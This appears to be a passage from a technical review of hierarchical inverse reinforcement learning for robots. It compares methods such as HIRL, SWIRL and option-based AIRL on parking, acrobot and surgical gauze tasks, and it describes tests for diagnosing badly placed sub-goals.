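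Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, replace the separate stopping rules with a chooser that acts at every step. Given the state $S_t$ and the previous option $Z_t$, it picks the next option $Z_{t+1}$, which may be the same one again. The option's policy then picks the action $A_t$. The probability of both choices is

$$\pi(Z_{t+1} \mid S_t, Z_t)\; \pi(A_t \mid S_t, Z_{t+1})$$

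If the state includes the previous option and the action includes the next one, the option-based policy is a single policy for an ordinary MDP, so AIRL applies to it directly. Adding the option to the state works like adding the progress index, except that the agent decides when the option changes.

Recordings don't usually show which option the expert was using, so Chen and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, as Nguyen and colleagues did, with a network that estimates the likely options for each recording. They also add a term based on directed information, a measure of how much the trajectory so far reveals about the current option. Without this term, one option could end up doing the whole task.

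The most relevant test is a simulated ant that has to push a box aside before it can enter a room. The expert scored 116.0 on average and the full method 113.9. Without the directed-information term, the average fell to 81.6, with a standard deviation of 39.8. With only three training runs, one bad run could account for most of that gap. The term also improved scores on two walking tasks, which have no sub-goals to complete, so its benefit is not specific to tasks with stages.

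*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method to a mixture of recordings from different tasks. It adds a second hidden label, which identifies the task, and infers both labels from the trajectories.

A chooser can return to an earlier option, which is useful if the robot drops something. But it can also skip a necessary stage, because nothing in these methods requires the agent to complete a list. The chooser adds only one piece of memory to the state, the current option. Two options would be enough for the corridor, one for each errand. For a task with four sub-goals in any order, the agent may need to distinguish 16 combinations of completed sub-goals, and a few options can't record them all. This isn't a problem when the agent can see what it has done, as with forks and knives on a table, but if the completed steps leave no visible trace,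 the agent also needs an explicit record of them.

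## Where splitting helps and where it slows learning

Splitting a task and rejoining its stages takes a lot of work, so it is only worthwhile if the robot learns faster or performs better than it would with a single reward. Splitting should help mainly because blind search gets harder very quickly as a task gets longer.

Consider a lock that opens after 12 correct choices in a row, each between two options. Someone who guesses at random, and learns only whether the whole sequence was right, needs $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ attempts on average. Now suppose the lock clicks after every four correct choices and keeps that progress. Each group of four has 16 possible sequences, so the three groups take 3 × 16 = 48 attempts on average, and each attempt is a third as long. Splitting $n$ choices into $k$ equal groups changes the expected number of attempts from

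$$2^n \quad \text{to} \quad k \cdot 2^{n/k}$$

Suppose a task takes 24 choices with two options each. A learner rewarded only at the end has about 16.8 million possible sequences to search. If a click confirms each correct group of four choices, the learner has only 96 to search, 16 for each of the six groups. Doubling the task from 12 choices to 24 doubles the search with clicks and multiplies it by 4,096 without them.

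To finish in 192 choices, the guesser has to recognise each finished group and the lock has to keep it. A robot usually starts each rollout from the beginning, so it has to repeat the stages it knows before it can practise the next one. Even if it repeats them perfectly, it makes 384 choices over the same 48 attempts. The groups also have to be independent. Gripping and flattening the gauze are not, because the first grip that works could be a poor start for flattening.

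The calculation also assumes that nothing guides the search between clicks. If the lock clicked after every correct choice, it would open after 24 attempts on average, and grouping the choices in fours would not help. A single reward can also guide the search this way if it rises steadily on the way to the goal. But Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) warn in *SWIRL* that in a task with many steps, even an inferred reward may come late and be hard to optimise.

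In the lock example, missing a sub-goal adds far more attempts than including a false one. Without the first click, the guesser would face eight choices at once and then four, which would take 256 + 16 = 272 attempts. A false sub-goal that required four irrelevant choices would only raise the total from 48 to 64. However, extra sub-goals also give the learner more stages to keep track of, which the lock example leaves out.

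### Parking with the speed visible or hidden

The clearest gains for HIRL and SWIRL come from simulated parallel parking. In HIRL's version, the car has 200 time steps to stop between two parked cars, within 15 degrees of the correct angle. At each step, the steering has a one in ten chance of shifting by 5 degrees, and hitting a parked car ends the run. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate sub-goals: getting the car into position and turning it to the correct angle for reversing.

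After 1,250 episodes of Q-learning, the policy trained on HIRL's reward parked successfully 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the unsplit baseline. A policy copied directly from the five demonstrations succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

HIRL's advantage was mostly in learning speed. Krishnan and colleagues report that it needed about a third as many time steps as unsplit IRL to reach a 60 per cent success rate, but 68 per cent as many to reach 80 per cent. The best scores at any point in training were 0.965 for HIRL and 0.950 for unsplit IRL, so with enough practice the split made little difference to the outcome.

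The researchers then hid the car's speed from the learner. At the same position and angle, the car may need to pull forward or reverse, depending on the stage, and without the speed the learner cannot tell which way the car is moving. After 2,000 episodes, HIRL parked the car 86 per cent of the time, while the unsplit baseline and the copied policy both stayed below 10 per cent.

SWIRL's version of this test used a slightly different car, with steering errors of 2.5 degrees. After 250,000 time steps, SWIRL succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for Q-learning and zero for both unsplit MaxEnt IRL and behavioural cloning. More training would not have closed this gap, because no fixed rule based only on position and angle can park the car reliably.

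### Separating memory from better rewards

HIRL gives the learner both a record of its progress and a new reward. Comparing HIRL with the endpoint model helps separate the effects of these two changes, because the endpoint model uses the same sub-goals but rewards closeness to the next one without fitting any weights. The table shows each method's best average score during training.

| Task | Q-learning | Unsplit IRL | Distance to next sub-goal | HIRL |
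|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion planning, version 1 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 1.830 | 1.835 |
| Motion planning, version 2 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 1.764 | 1.827 |
| Parking, speed visible | 0.911 | 0.950 | 0.991 | 0.965 |
| Parking, speed hidden | 0.311 | 0.444 | 0.934 | 0.958 |
| Acrobot | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.987 |

The motion-planning tasks include the grid with two goals on either side of a narrow passage. If each goal is worth one point, as the scores suggest, the methods without a progress record typically collected only one reward, while both methods with sub-goals usually collected both. HIRL's fitted reward barely improved on the plain distance, so nearly all of the gain in the best score came from remembering which goal the agent had reached. The same was true of the parking task with the speed hidden.

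The acrobot has a single goal, and all four methods eventually scored above 0.9, but they learned at different speeds. The area under the learning curve, which adds up the expected reward over all of training, was 65.5 for HIRL, 44.1 for unsplit IRL and 20.9 for the distance reward. On this task, splitting sped up learning with HIRL's fitted reward but slowed it with the cruder distance reward.

HIRL's table lists the same areas for the first motion-planning task as for parking with the speed visible, both for HIRL and for unsplit IRL. The Q-learning areas for the two tasks, 10.976 and 109.76, differ only in the position of the decimal point. Neither column is therefore reliable evidence of how much faster HIRL learned. The best scores do not have this problem, since they differ between the two columns.

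On the two-goal grid, HIRL also learned faster than a method that treated the two stages as separate reinforcement learning problems. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to structure that the stages share. For example, squares far from both goals have little value in either stage, and separate learners each have to learn this.

### Difficulty, demonstrations and practice

The lock calculation predicts larger gains on harder tasks, and another parking test supports this prediction. Krishnan and colleagues varied the gap between the parked cars while keeping the number of practice episodes and the five demonstrations fixed. HIRL and ordinary reinforcement learning performed similarly when the gap was wide, but HIRL's advantage grew as the gap narrowed.

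Copying the demonstrations was the best choice only when the car's movement had no randomness. A policy copied from five demonstrations then parked perfectly, but even a small amount of noise reduced its success. With noise, the copied policy needed 40 demonstrations to match HIRL after 250 episodes of practice. On the acrobot, copying overtook HIRL, which had 100,000 time steps of practice, only after 25 demonstrations.

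SWIRL showed a similar pattern in tests. With 500 practice rollouts for parking and 3,000 for the acrobot, it came within 20 per cent of its best reward on both tasks using five demonstrations. Behavioural cloning needed more than ten times as many demonstrations to perform comparably. These results favour practice over copying, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting the task, because the cloned policies had no practice.

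A fairer comparison gave every method both demonstrations and practice:

- Q-learning that started from values fitted to the demonstrations did little better than Q-learning from a random start. Expert demonstrations rarely contain failures, so they give the learner no low values to avoid.
- A single quadratic reward from IRL helped a great deal on parking, presumably because it gave the car some direction towards the goal.
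- SWIRL needed the fewest rollouts on both tasks. Its lead over plain Q-learning was larger on parking, which has clearer stages.

The researchers repeated both tasks 100 times with newly sampled sets of demonstrations to check whether the results depended on which demonstrations were chosen. Two standard deviations of the average reward were smaller than the improvement they had reported for SWIRL. Both SWIRL and unsplit IRL learned faster when given the true dynamics instead of estimates, so part of the difficulty for both methods came from estimating the dynamics from a few demonstrations.

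These tasks are all small and simulated, and the baselines date from the same period. The copied policies were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and the single reward came from MaxEnt IRL, a method from 2008. Newer methods for learning a single reward could narrow the gap.

### Sub-goals after the surroundings change

A position can remain a good sub-goal even if the robot needs different actions to get there. SWIRL tested this by collecting demonstrations under one set of dynamics and training the robot under another. In the changed parking task, turning right also made the car accelerate. A policy trained to imitate 100 demonstrations parked successfully 95 per cent of the time in the original task but hit a parked car every time in the changed one.

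The methods that transferred a reward and then trained for 500 rollouts performed much better. SWIRL's success fell by 16 per cent with rewards based on spread, and by less with MaxEnt IRL. Q-learning performed about the same in both settings because it didn't use the demonstrations. Unsplit IRL also transferred fairly well, so on this task the advantage over copying came mainly from transferring a reward instead of a policy.

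The difference between the two was clearer in the acrobot experiment. The researchers lengthened the pendulum's second link and gave each method 3,000 rollouts. The copied policy failed as soon as the length changed, and unsplit IRL had little advantage over Q-learning. SWIRL kept working until the change became large. By then the task may have needed different stages, or the longer pendulum may have been unable to reach one of the old transition regions.

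HIRL's tests moved the objects but left the dynamics unchanged. Its policies tolerated changes in the car's starting position well, and changes in the positions of the parked cars up to a point. But a new obstacle on top of a transition region would prevent the robot from ever finishing that stage.

### Tensioning and cutting gauze

SWIRL's tests on a real surgical robot began with the gauze task. Clips held the gauze at its two far corners, and the robot moved 2 mm at a time. The score adds up how uneven the gauze is during the task, so scores closer to zero are better.

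| Method | Practice rollouts | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 100 | −8,210 | Never grasped the gauze |
| One cloned policy | 0 | −7,591 | Reached the gauze but did not grasp it |
| One cloned policy per segment | 0 | −3,516 | Completed the task |
| SWIRL | 100 | −3,110 | Completed the task with the best score |

All the methods except the first had 15 demonstrations. Dividing the demonstrations and cloning each part produced most of the improvement, without a learned reward or further practice. Training on the local rewards then raised the score from −3,516 to −3,110, reducing unevenness by about 12 per cent. SWIRL's abstract gives this improvement over segmented cloning as 36 per cent, which doesn't match the two scores.

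The local rewards alone were also not enough. When SWIRL started without the cloned policies, it succeeded only in the first two of the four steps.

In the cutting task, the robot moved to the start of a marked line and then followed it. SWIRL identified these two stages from five human-guided demonstrations, all on straight lines, and then practised for 25 episodes before the evaluation. A trial counted as a success if the robot started within 1 cm of the right place and stayed within 1 cm of the line. SWIRL succeeded in 11 of 15 trials on a mixture of straight and curved lines. Two failures came from errors in position or tracking, and the other two from the gauze deforming during the cut.

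Neither Q-learning nor a single cloned policy could do the whole task, so the researchers trained a cloned policy for each stage and compared the average tracking errors, in centimetres, on lines of increasing curvature.

| Radius of curve | Cloned policy for the stage | SWIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 4.0 cm | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 cm | 1.21 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 cm | 3.03 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 cm | No result | 0.87 |
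| 2.0 cm | No result | 1.45 |
| 1.5 cm | No result | 2.44 |

The two methods were almost equally accurate on the straight lines that the demonstrations covered. SWIRL did much better on curves because its reward depends on the distance to the line, which still applies when the line bends. Both methods used separate stages, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the benefit of the learned reward and extra practice than for the benefit of splitting the task.

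The two robot experiments show that splitting a task can make cloning and practice work on real robots. Neither included IRL on the unsplit task, so the only direct evidence against inferring a single reward for the whole task comes from simulation.

### Tasks where the split got in the way

Krishnan and colleagues also built tasks where they expected splitting to help less or do harm. The table gives both the best score and the area under the learning curve, because the same method does not always do best on both.

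| Task and measure | Q-learning | Unsplit IRL | Distance to next sub-goal | HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, best score | 0.960 | 0.914 | 0.944 | 0.924 |
| Maze, area | 2.575 | 3.575 | −0.448 | 1.448 |
| Pinball, best score | 0.481 | 0.424 | 0.793 | 0.722 |
| Pinball, area | 6.941 | 10.904 | 9.315 | 8.331 |
| Two-Rooms, best score | 1.090 | 0.759 | 1.751 | 1.577 |
| Two-Rooms, area | 16.270 | 16.270 | 18.953 | 17.141 |

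The Maze is a grid of 11 by 10 squares with one clear path and no random movement. A demonstration of that path shows the learner which squares to visit, so a single inferred reward can guide it all the way. Adding sub-goals reduced the area under the learning curve by about 60 per cent, and HIRL learned even more slowly than Q-learning without demonstrations. All four methods still reached similar best scores.

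The extra stages probably explain the delay. Suppose HIRL places four sub-goals along the path, the last at the exit. A table that pairs every square with the current stage then has up to 440 entries per action instead of 110. An agent that wanders back past a sub-goal returns to familiar squares in a new stage, where it has no useful values yet. Plain distance to the next sub-goal did worst, perhaps because the straight line to a sub-goal in a maze often runs through a wall.

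In Pinball, the agent tilts a table to move a ball among obstacles. Every bounce changes how the ball moves, so HIRL marked bounces as the ends of stages even though hitting an obstacle is not a goal. Unsplit IRL had the largest area, at 10.904 compared with HIRL's 8.331. But HIRL's best score was 0.722, compared with 0.424 for unsplit IRL and 0.793 for the distance reward. The unnecessary sub-goals slowed learning overall, but the agent eventually did better with them than with unsplit IRL, so the split would suit someone who cared only about the final policy and the single reward would suit someone with little time to train.

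In Two-Rooms, the agent has to pass through a narrow opening, collect a reward in the second room and return to its starting point within 50 steps. Keeping track of progress helped, since both split methods had higher best scores than both unsplit ones. But the simple distance reward did better than HIRL on both measures. One possible reason is that HIRL's additive form cannot reverse the direction of its reward between the outward and return journeys.

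Two-Rooms also shows that an agent can get this memory without sub-goals. The rooms are so close together that a short list of recent states shows whether the agent has collected the first reward. An agent with such a list learned slightly faster than HIRL, which came within 7 per cent of its rate. In a larger building, the list would have to be much longer, but the progress index would stay the same size.

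### Setting a table with a hand-made hierarchy

An early application outside the original group suggests that splitting also lets each stage ignore most of the world. In *Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Motion Capture Data*, Prakash (2019) modelled how people set a table for one, using 21 recordings from a motion-capture suit. The room held four cups, four plates, a jug and a bowl, spread over a table and two shelves. The finished table needed one cup, one plate and either the jug or the bowl. Some recordings started with too many items on the table, so the person had to clear a few away first.

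Unlike HIRL, which finds the stages from the recordings, this model had three levels that Prakash designed by hand:

1. The top level counts the items on the table and the shelves, and picks a job such as moving a plate to the table. It has 75 states.
2. The middle level has a separate policy for each of the six jobs, with actions such as walking to a shelf or grasping a cup. Four of these policies have 100 states each, and the two for the jug and bowl have 36.
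3. The bottom level plans a walking route around the furniture, using a map of rewards that MaxEnt IRL learned from the recorded paths.

The upper two levels have 547 states in total, while a single model that tracked the person's zone, the item in their hand and the number of each kind of item in every place would need 15,300. Part of the saving comes from the fact that each policy can ignore items irrelevant to its job, such as cups when moving plates. The top level also allows the jobs to be done in any order, whereas SWIRL uses a fixed list.

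Prakash tested the model by leaving out one recording at a time, learning from the others and comparing the result with the recording left out. The success rate was 83 per cent at the top level and averaged 84 per cent for the six middle-level policies. Adding distances or walking routes as features clearly improved the middle level.

Some differences from the recordings were harmless. In one case the model fetched a cup before a plate and the person did the reverse, but both finished with the same items on the table. Some policies also got stuck moving back and forth between states, which could matter more. The thesis does not compare the hierarchy with a single reward, so its success rates can't show how much splitting the task contributed.

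### A denser reward without stages

If a task is hard only because its reward comes late, adding rewards for earlier steps may be simpler than splitting the task. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this without sub-goals. Its method, time-weighted contrastive reward learning, uses both successful and failed runs, treating the later states of a success as promising and the later states of a failure as bad.

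For a run of $T$ steps, the weight of the state at time $t$ is

$$w(t) = 1 - \big[1 - p(t)\big]^t, \qquad p(t) = \frac{\exp(\alpha t) - 1}{\exp(\alpha T) - 1}$$

Here $p(t)$ goes from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weight rises towards the end. With $T = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights at steps 2, 5, 8 and 10 are about 0.02, 0.33, 0.97 and 1. A neural network learns to predict $w(t)$ for states in successful runs and $-w(t)$ for states in failed ones. The agent practises with these predictions as its reward, adds its own successful and failed runs to the data, and retrains the network.

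The formula assumes that at each step the agent has some chance of entering either the goal or a trap it cannot leave, such as when it has pushed an object off a table. The derivation starts with a constant chance, then replaces it with one that grows over time. With a changing chance, the exact probability would be a product of different values, so $w(t)$ is better understood as an adjustable curve.

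Li and colleagues compared their method with six others on eight simulated tasks. None of the other methods splits the task into stages. The table gives the average final return over five training runs for five of the tasks. Higher returns are better.

| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method | MaxEnt IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 273.1 | 208.2 | 161.3 |
| Maze with traps, version 1 | 253.1 | 196.3 | 129.7 |
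| Maze with traps, version 2 | 201.3 | 113.9 | 77.9 |
| Robot arm, reaching | −5.98 | −5.97 | −5.97 |
| Robot arm, pushing an object | −34.9 | −76.1 | −96.5 |

TW-CRL had the highest average on seven of the eight tasks and nearly tied for the highest on the eighth, reaching. Replacing the time weights with a constant +1 for success and −1 for failure slowed learning in the trap mazes and lowered the final returns. Removing either the successes or the failures also slowed learning. In the first trap maze, the agent found a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations contained.

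MaxEnt IRL is also the unsplit method that HIRL and SWIRL beat. Its low returns in these mazes suggest that HIRL and SWIRL did better partly because the single reward they were compared with was fairly weak. These results don't compare TW-CRL with SWIRL on the same tasks, which would test this directly.

A denser reward does not remove the need for memory. In the corridor, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 and the labels from the six-move demonstration averaged for each cell, the reward rises from 0.17 at cell 1 to 0.40 at cell 3 and 1.00 at cell 5. The agent would therefore go straight to cell 5 and skip the first errand. Its failures would then lower the reward at cell 5, but a reward with only one number per cell cannot make the agent go left first and then right.

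Adding the bit changes the labels along the demonstrated route to 0, 0.03, 0.17, 0.45, 0.80, 0.99 and 1, so every correct move leads to a higher reward. The agent then needs a record of its progress but no separate local rewards.

### Conditions that favour a split

The case for splitting a task is strongest when the right action depends on something the robot has done but can no longer see, because practice and a denser reward cannot supply that information. It makes sense to try a progress index with a simple distance reward first, since that was enough for most of the improvement on the two-goal tasks and on parking with the speed hidden. A few recent observations may be easier to use than the index if they reveal the same information.

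When the robot can already see its progress, the case for splitting depends on how often it reaches the goal during practice and how well a single reward guides it there. Splitting has more room to help on a long task with a narrow margin for error than on a short one with an obvious route. GORDON's comparison fits this pattern. Its success rate with hand-written rewards rose from zero to 49 per cent after a split by stage, although the split version also had a motion planner. Sub-goals can also help without a fixed order, as they did in ddBNIRL, where they improved generalisation from small amounts of data.

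The sub-goals also have to be places that the robot needs to reach. A change in the demonstrations caused by physics, such as a bounce, can add a stage that brings the robot no closer to finishing. The real stage endings must stay reachable when the surroundings change. Early in training, the robot also needs a way to get to the later stages, such as a cloned policy or a reset that starts it there.

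## Testing a split and tracing its failures

A mistake in the first step of a split may not show until the last step. HIRL and SWIRL don't revise the sub-goals after finding them, so a misplaced one can go unnoticed until the robot fails to learn. That failure could also come from a poor local reward or too little practice. Checking the sub-goals first takes less work, because the robot doesn't have to practice.

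### Refitting on part of the demonstrations

To test a split, we can leave out one demonstration, find the sub-goals again from the rest, and see whether they stay in the same places. We can then check whether the left-out demonstration passes through the new regions in order, as a successful run should. The table shows this test for the three recordings of a gripper on a rail, in which the gripper slowed near 12 cm.

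| Left out | Transitions in the other two | Centre | 95 per cent region | Left-out run enters it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 and 13 cm | 12 cm | 10.0 to 14.0 cm | Yes |
| B | 12 and 13 cm | 12.5 cm | 11.5 to 13.5 cm | Yes |
| C | 12 and 11 cm | 11.5 cm | 10.5 to 12.5 cm | No |

The centre never moves by more than half a centimetre, so the sub-goal is stable. But the last row shows that demonstration C has no recorded position inside the region, because it goes from 10 to 13 cm in a single step. The split would therefore treat this successful run as stuck in its first stage. Widening the region would fix this, and so would checking whether the path crosses the region between readings.

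SWIRL repeated its tests with 100 resampled sets of demonstrations and measured how well the robot learned, but not where the sub-goals fell. A robot may learn equally well from sub-goals in different places, so similar learning results would not show that the sub-goals stayed in the same places.

The subsets should not be too small, or the method will look less stable than it is. Suppose half of all demonstrators hesitate at the same spot. SWIRL keeps a sub-goal only if every demonstration in the subset has it, so it would keep the hesitation as a sub-goal in a quarter of subsets of two, but in only 3 per cent of subsets of five.

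A stable sub-goal can still be useless. If the ball in Pinball bounced off the same obstacle in every demonstration, the bounce would pass this test.

### Comparing with simpler rewards

Whether a split helps has to be tested by training with it. Krishnan and colleagues compared HIRL with two alternatives: a single reward for the unsplit task, and a reward based only on the distance to the next sub-goal. Both comparisons are worth repeating, with the same demonstrations and the same amount of training for each method. If the split does no better than the single reward, the task may not need stages, or the sub-goals may be wrong. If it beats the single reward but not the distance reward, most of the benefit comes from the progress index, and the fitted rewards add little.

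A further version, with hand-placed sub-goals, helps to distinguish wrong sub-goals from unnecessary ones. Krishnan and colleagues report that, on the tasks where they knew the right answer, HIRL came within 10 per cent of the highest reward achieved with perfect prior knowledge. A much larger gap would suggest that the segmentation is at fault. If the version with hand-placed sub-goals does just as badly, the fault is more likely to lie in the local rewards, the training or the decision to split.

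All these versions need scoring by the task's own success signal, not by the number of regions reached. A car can pass through every region and still stop at the wrong angle. It can also park correctly while missing one region, in which case that sub-goal was not necessary.

### Counting successes stage by stage

An overall success rate doesn't show which stage is failing. If four stages each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds $0.95^4 \approx 81$ per cent of the time. If one of them drops to 70 per cent, the overall rate falls to $0.95^3 \times 0.70 \approx 60$ per cent. The table gives the expected counts for 200 rollouts when the second stage is the weak one.

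| Stage | Rollouts that start it | Rollouts that finish it | Cumulative success | Success given the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 190 | 133 | 67% | 70% |
| 3 | 133 | 126 | 63% | 95% |
| 4 | 126 | 120 | 60% | 95% |

The cumulative column shows how far the robot gets, and the last column shows where it fails most often. Raising the second stage's success rate to 95 per cent would lift the whole task's rate from 60 to 81 per cent, while making any one of the other stages perfect would lift it only to 63 per cent.

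The last column is easy to misread. Later stages get fewer attempts. With 20 rollouts instead of 200, the fourth stage would get about 13, and one more failure would lower its success rate by about 8 points. Earlier stages also determine which cases the later ones receive. If the robot learns to grip awkwardly folded gauze, the flattening stage will start receiving it, and that stage's success rate may fall even though its policy hasn't changed.

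Once a weak stage is found, the next test is to start it from states in the demonstrations. If the policy succeeds from those states, the hand-over from the previous stage is probably causing the failure. If the robot instead hovers just outside the transition region until time runs out, the local rewards may give a higher return for waiting than for finishing.

### Too many stages

Unneeded sub-goals slowed HIRL in the Maze and Pinball tests. Typical signs of unneeded sub-goals are neighbouring segments with almost the same motion and a stage that nearly every rollout finishes within a few steps.

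One remedy for over-segmentation is to merge similar segments. *Unsupervised Trajectory Segmentation and Promoting of Multi-Modal Surgical Demonstrations* (2018) describes over-segmentation as a general weakness of the best existing methods. It compares clusters by their main directions of variation, average values, shared information, and how closely their paths match after being stretched or compressed in time (dynamic time warping). A review, *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), describes a majority vote that uses both motion and video to remove false transitions. Another method in the review starts from the finest possible cuts and merges neighbours step by step. It lets a moment belong partly to two gestures, since one often blends into the next.

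These measures can give different results for the same pair of segments. In the corridor, the segments 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3 lie along the same line and have the same average position. A program that compared only those two properties would merge them and lose the first errand. Dynamic time warping preserves the order of the positions, so it tells them apart.

Merging also can't remove a sub-goal at a bounce, because the ball moves differently before and after it. In that case, the practical test is to delete the sub-goal, retrain, and see whether the robot does worse.

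### A sub-goal lost because of one recording

SWIRL's pruning rule has the opposite problem: it can discard real sub-goals. Suppose the first pass marks a real transition in 95 per cent of demonstrations, independently each time. The chance that it marks the transition in all 15 gauze demonstrations is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46 per cent, so SWIRL would lose this sub-goal more often than not, and collecting more demonstrations would make the loss more likely.

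The refitting test reveals the problem, because the missing sub-goal appears when one particular demonstration is left out. Lowering the threshold usually solves it. The surgical version of transition state clustering uses an 80 per cent rule, which here means requiring 12 of the 15 demonstrations. This would keep the real transition more than 99 per cent of the time, while a chance change that occurs in half the recordings would pass only about 2 per cent of the time.

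Before lowering the threshold, someone should watch the recording that caused the trouble. The program may have missed a step that the person performed. But if the person skipped the step and still succeeded, the step is optional, and a progress index that requires it would force the robot to do something unnecessary.

### Demonstrations in different orders

Suppose half the demonstrators laying a table put down the fork first and the other half put down the knife first. If the program clusters by place and time, it finds an early and a late cluster for each item, each with half of the demonstrations. SWIRL's rule then prunes all four clusters, leaving no stages even though the task has some. Clustering by place alone keeps one region for each item, but their average times are nearly equal, so the order assigned to them is arbitrary. This failure shows up as half of the demonstrations visiting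 the two regions in the reverse of that order.

If the sub-goals occur in only a few different orders across the demonstrations, the demonstrations can be grouped by order, with one split per group. This leaves little data in each group, because three sub-goals have six possible orders and 15 demonstrations would give only two or three per order.

Krishnan and colleagues sketch a more general solution, which they call a composite task. Its state is the current sub-task together with the state where the previous one ended, and each action chooses the next sub-task. The agent can therefore learn an order that depends on how earlier sub-tasks turned out. They left the algorithm to future work. Later, option-based methods that learn which sub-task to choose addressed much the same problem.

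### Too many features to cluster

Every cluster needs a covariance matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of features. The eight features of the gauze task require 36 separate numbers per cluster. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 features and would require about 8.4 million.

A cluster with one transition from each of 15 demonstrations has too few points to fit a usable ellipsoid when the state has more than 14 dimensions. Fifteen points can vary in at most 14 independent directions, so the ellipsoid has no width in the remaining directions, and a new state will almost never fall inside it. Adding a constant to the variances gives the ellipsoid some width, but then what counts as reaching the sub-goal depends on the constant. The sign of this failure is that even successful demonstrations miss the regions when they are left out of the fit.

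The usual remedy is to compress the images first. An earlier extension of transition state clustering took its features from VGGNet, a network for recognising objects in photographs. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* describes a later version that uses an encoder-decoder, which reduces each frame to a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the frame from them. The network keeps whatever helps it rebuild the frame, which may include shadows, and may lose small details such as whether the gripper is holding the thread. The refitting test is therefore worth repeating with the new features.

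### A sub-goal that the robot can no longer reach

When a new obstacle covers a transition region, the robot completes the earlier stages as usual and then gets stuck. As a safeguard, SWIRL proposes tracking during learning which regions the robot can still reach, but its experiments did not test this.

In rollouts, a region the robot hasn't reached yet looks the same as one it can't reach. If the robot had a 3 per cent chance of arriving in each rollout, it would still miss 100 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Early in training, its chance of arriving may be far lower. A motion planner with a map of the obstacles can often determine more quickly whether the region is reachable.

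Once it is clear that the region is blocked, someone can move the region, record new demonstrations or let the robot skip it. Skipping is acceptable only if the task can succeed without the sub-goal, and the recordings may not show whether it can.

### When a sub-goal is only a means

A split can pass all these checks and still reward the wrong thing. People often pass through a place only because it is on their way. Suppose every demonstrator walks 20 steps from a workbench to a store room and passes through a hall halfway. The hall becomes a stable sub-goal, and a robot trained with SWIRL learns to reach the store room every time. Then someone opens a side door that bypasses the hall and shortens the walk to 8 steps. The robot will still go through the hall, however long it practises, because it gets no credit for reaching the store room until it has visited the hall.

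No test in the original building can expose this, because every route to the store room led through the hall. If the designer has a reliable success signal, they can fix the problem simply by rewarding actual success, subtracting a small penalty for each step and using the sub-goals only as a shaping potential. The hall sub-goal then still guides the robot early in training, but the side door is the best route once it opens. Without a success signal, the learner has to infer the person's final goal from their behaviour.

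*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as planners who use sub-routines. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. If this person takes a taxi, an IRL method that models people as considering every option might assign reward to sitting in taxis. In the paper's model, the stages come from how the person plans, and the reward belongs to the task as a whole.

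The sub-routines are options, and a single action counts as an option that lasts one step. The person chooses between options by the same softmax rule that BNIRL applies to actions, and $\beta$ again sets how reliably they pick the best one, but here the Q-values assume that the person will keep choosing imperfectly. In the experiments, the person is more reliable at carrying out a sub-routine than at choosing one, as with a well-practised skill.

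A recording shows the actions but not the options behind them. Three steps north could be three separate decisions or one decision to go to the station. The learner therefore adds up every sequence of options $\mathcal{T}_i$ that could have produced the recording:

$$P(\text{actions} \mid \theta) = \sum_i P(\text{actions} \mid \mathcal{T}_i)\; P(\mathcal{T}_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the reward. Multiplying by the prior probability of each $\theta$ and rescaling gives the probability of that reward after seeing the recording.

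Suppose, for example, that a driver goes to the shops by way of her office, which is a detour. She may like the road past the office, or she may just know how to get to work. Assume that the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, and that a driver who plans every turn would make the detour 50 per cent of the time if she liked the road and 5 per cent of the time if she didn't. After one detour, the probability that she likes the road is 91 per cent, and after two it is 99 per cent. But if she has a "go to work" routine that makes the detour 40 per cent likely whether or not she likes the road, the detour gives no evidence about her taste in roads, however often she makes it.

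### The taxi and Wikipedia tests

Cundy and Filan first tested the method on a simulated taxi, a standard problem from Dietterich's work on MAXQ. The taxi moves on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and gains 20 for a delivery. In their version, the taxi loses no points for entering certain cells, up to five in total, and the learner must work out which ones. They count about 6.7 million possible rewards, but that treats the same cells in a different order as a different reward, and there are only 68,406 distinct sets.

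The simulated driver had routines for reaching cells near two of the landmarks. These routines were useful but not always part of the best route. When the learner was given the routines, it kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as data from more trips came in. With ordinary Bayesian IRL, that probability moved toward zero.

In a harder version, the learner knew only that the driver had up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. That allows 697 sets of routines. After five trips, the hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. Both figures assume the correct value of $\beta$. The simulated driver followed the same model that the learner used, so the test shows how badly inference can go when it ignores sub-routines, but not whether real people plan this way.

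The second test used paths recorded from people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Cundy and Filan tried to predict the target article from the clicks so far. They gave the simulated player routines for reaching the articles that players visited most often, such as "United States" and "Europe". They fitted the model to half of the recorded paths and tested it on the other half. They excluded paths that used the browser's back button, because the state would otherwise have needed to include earlier pages.

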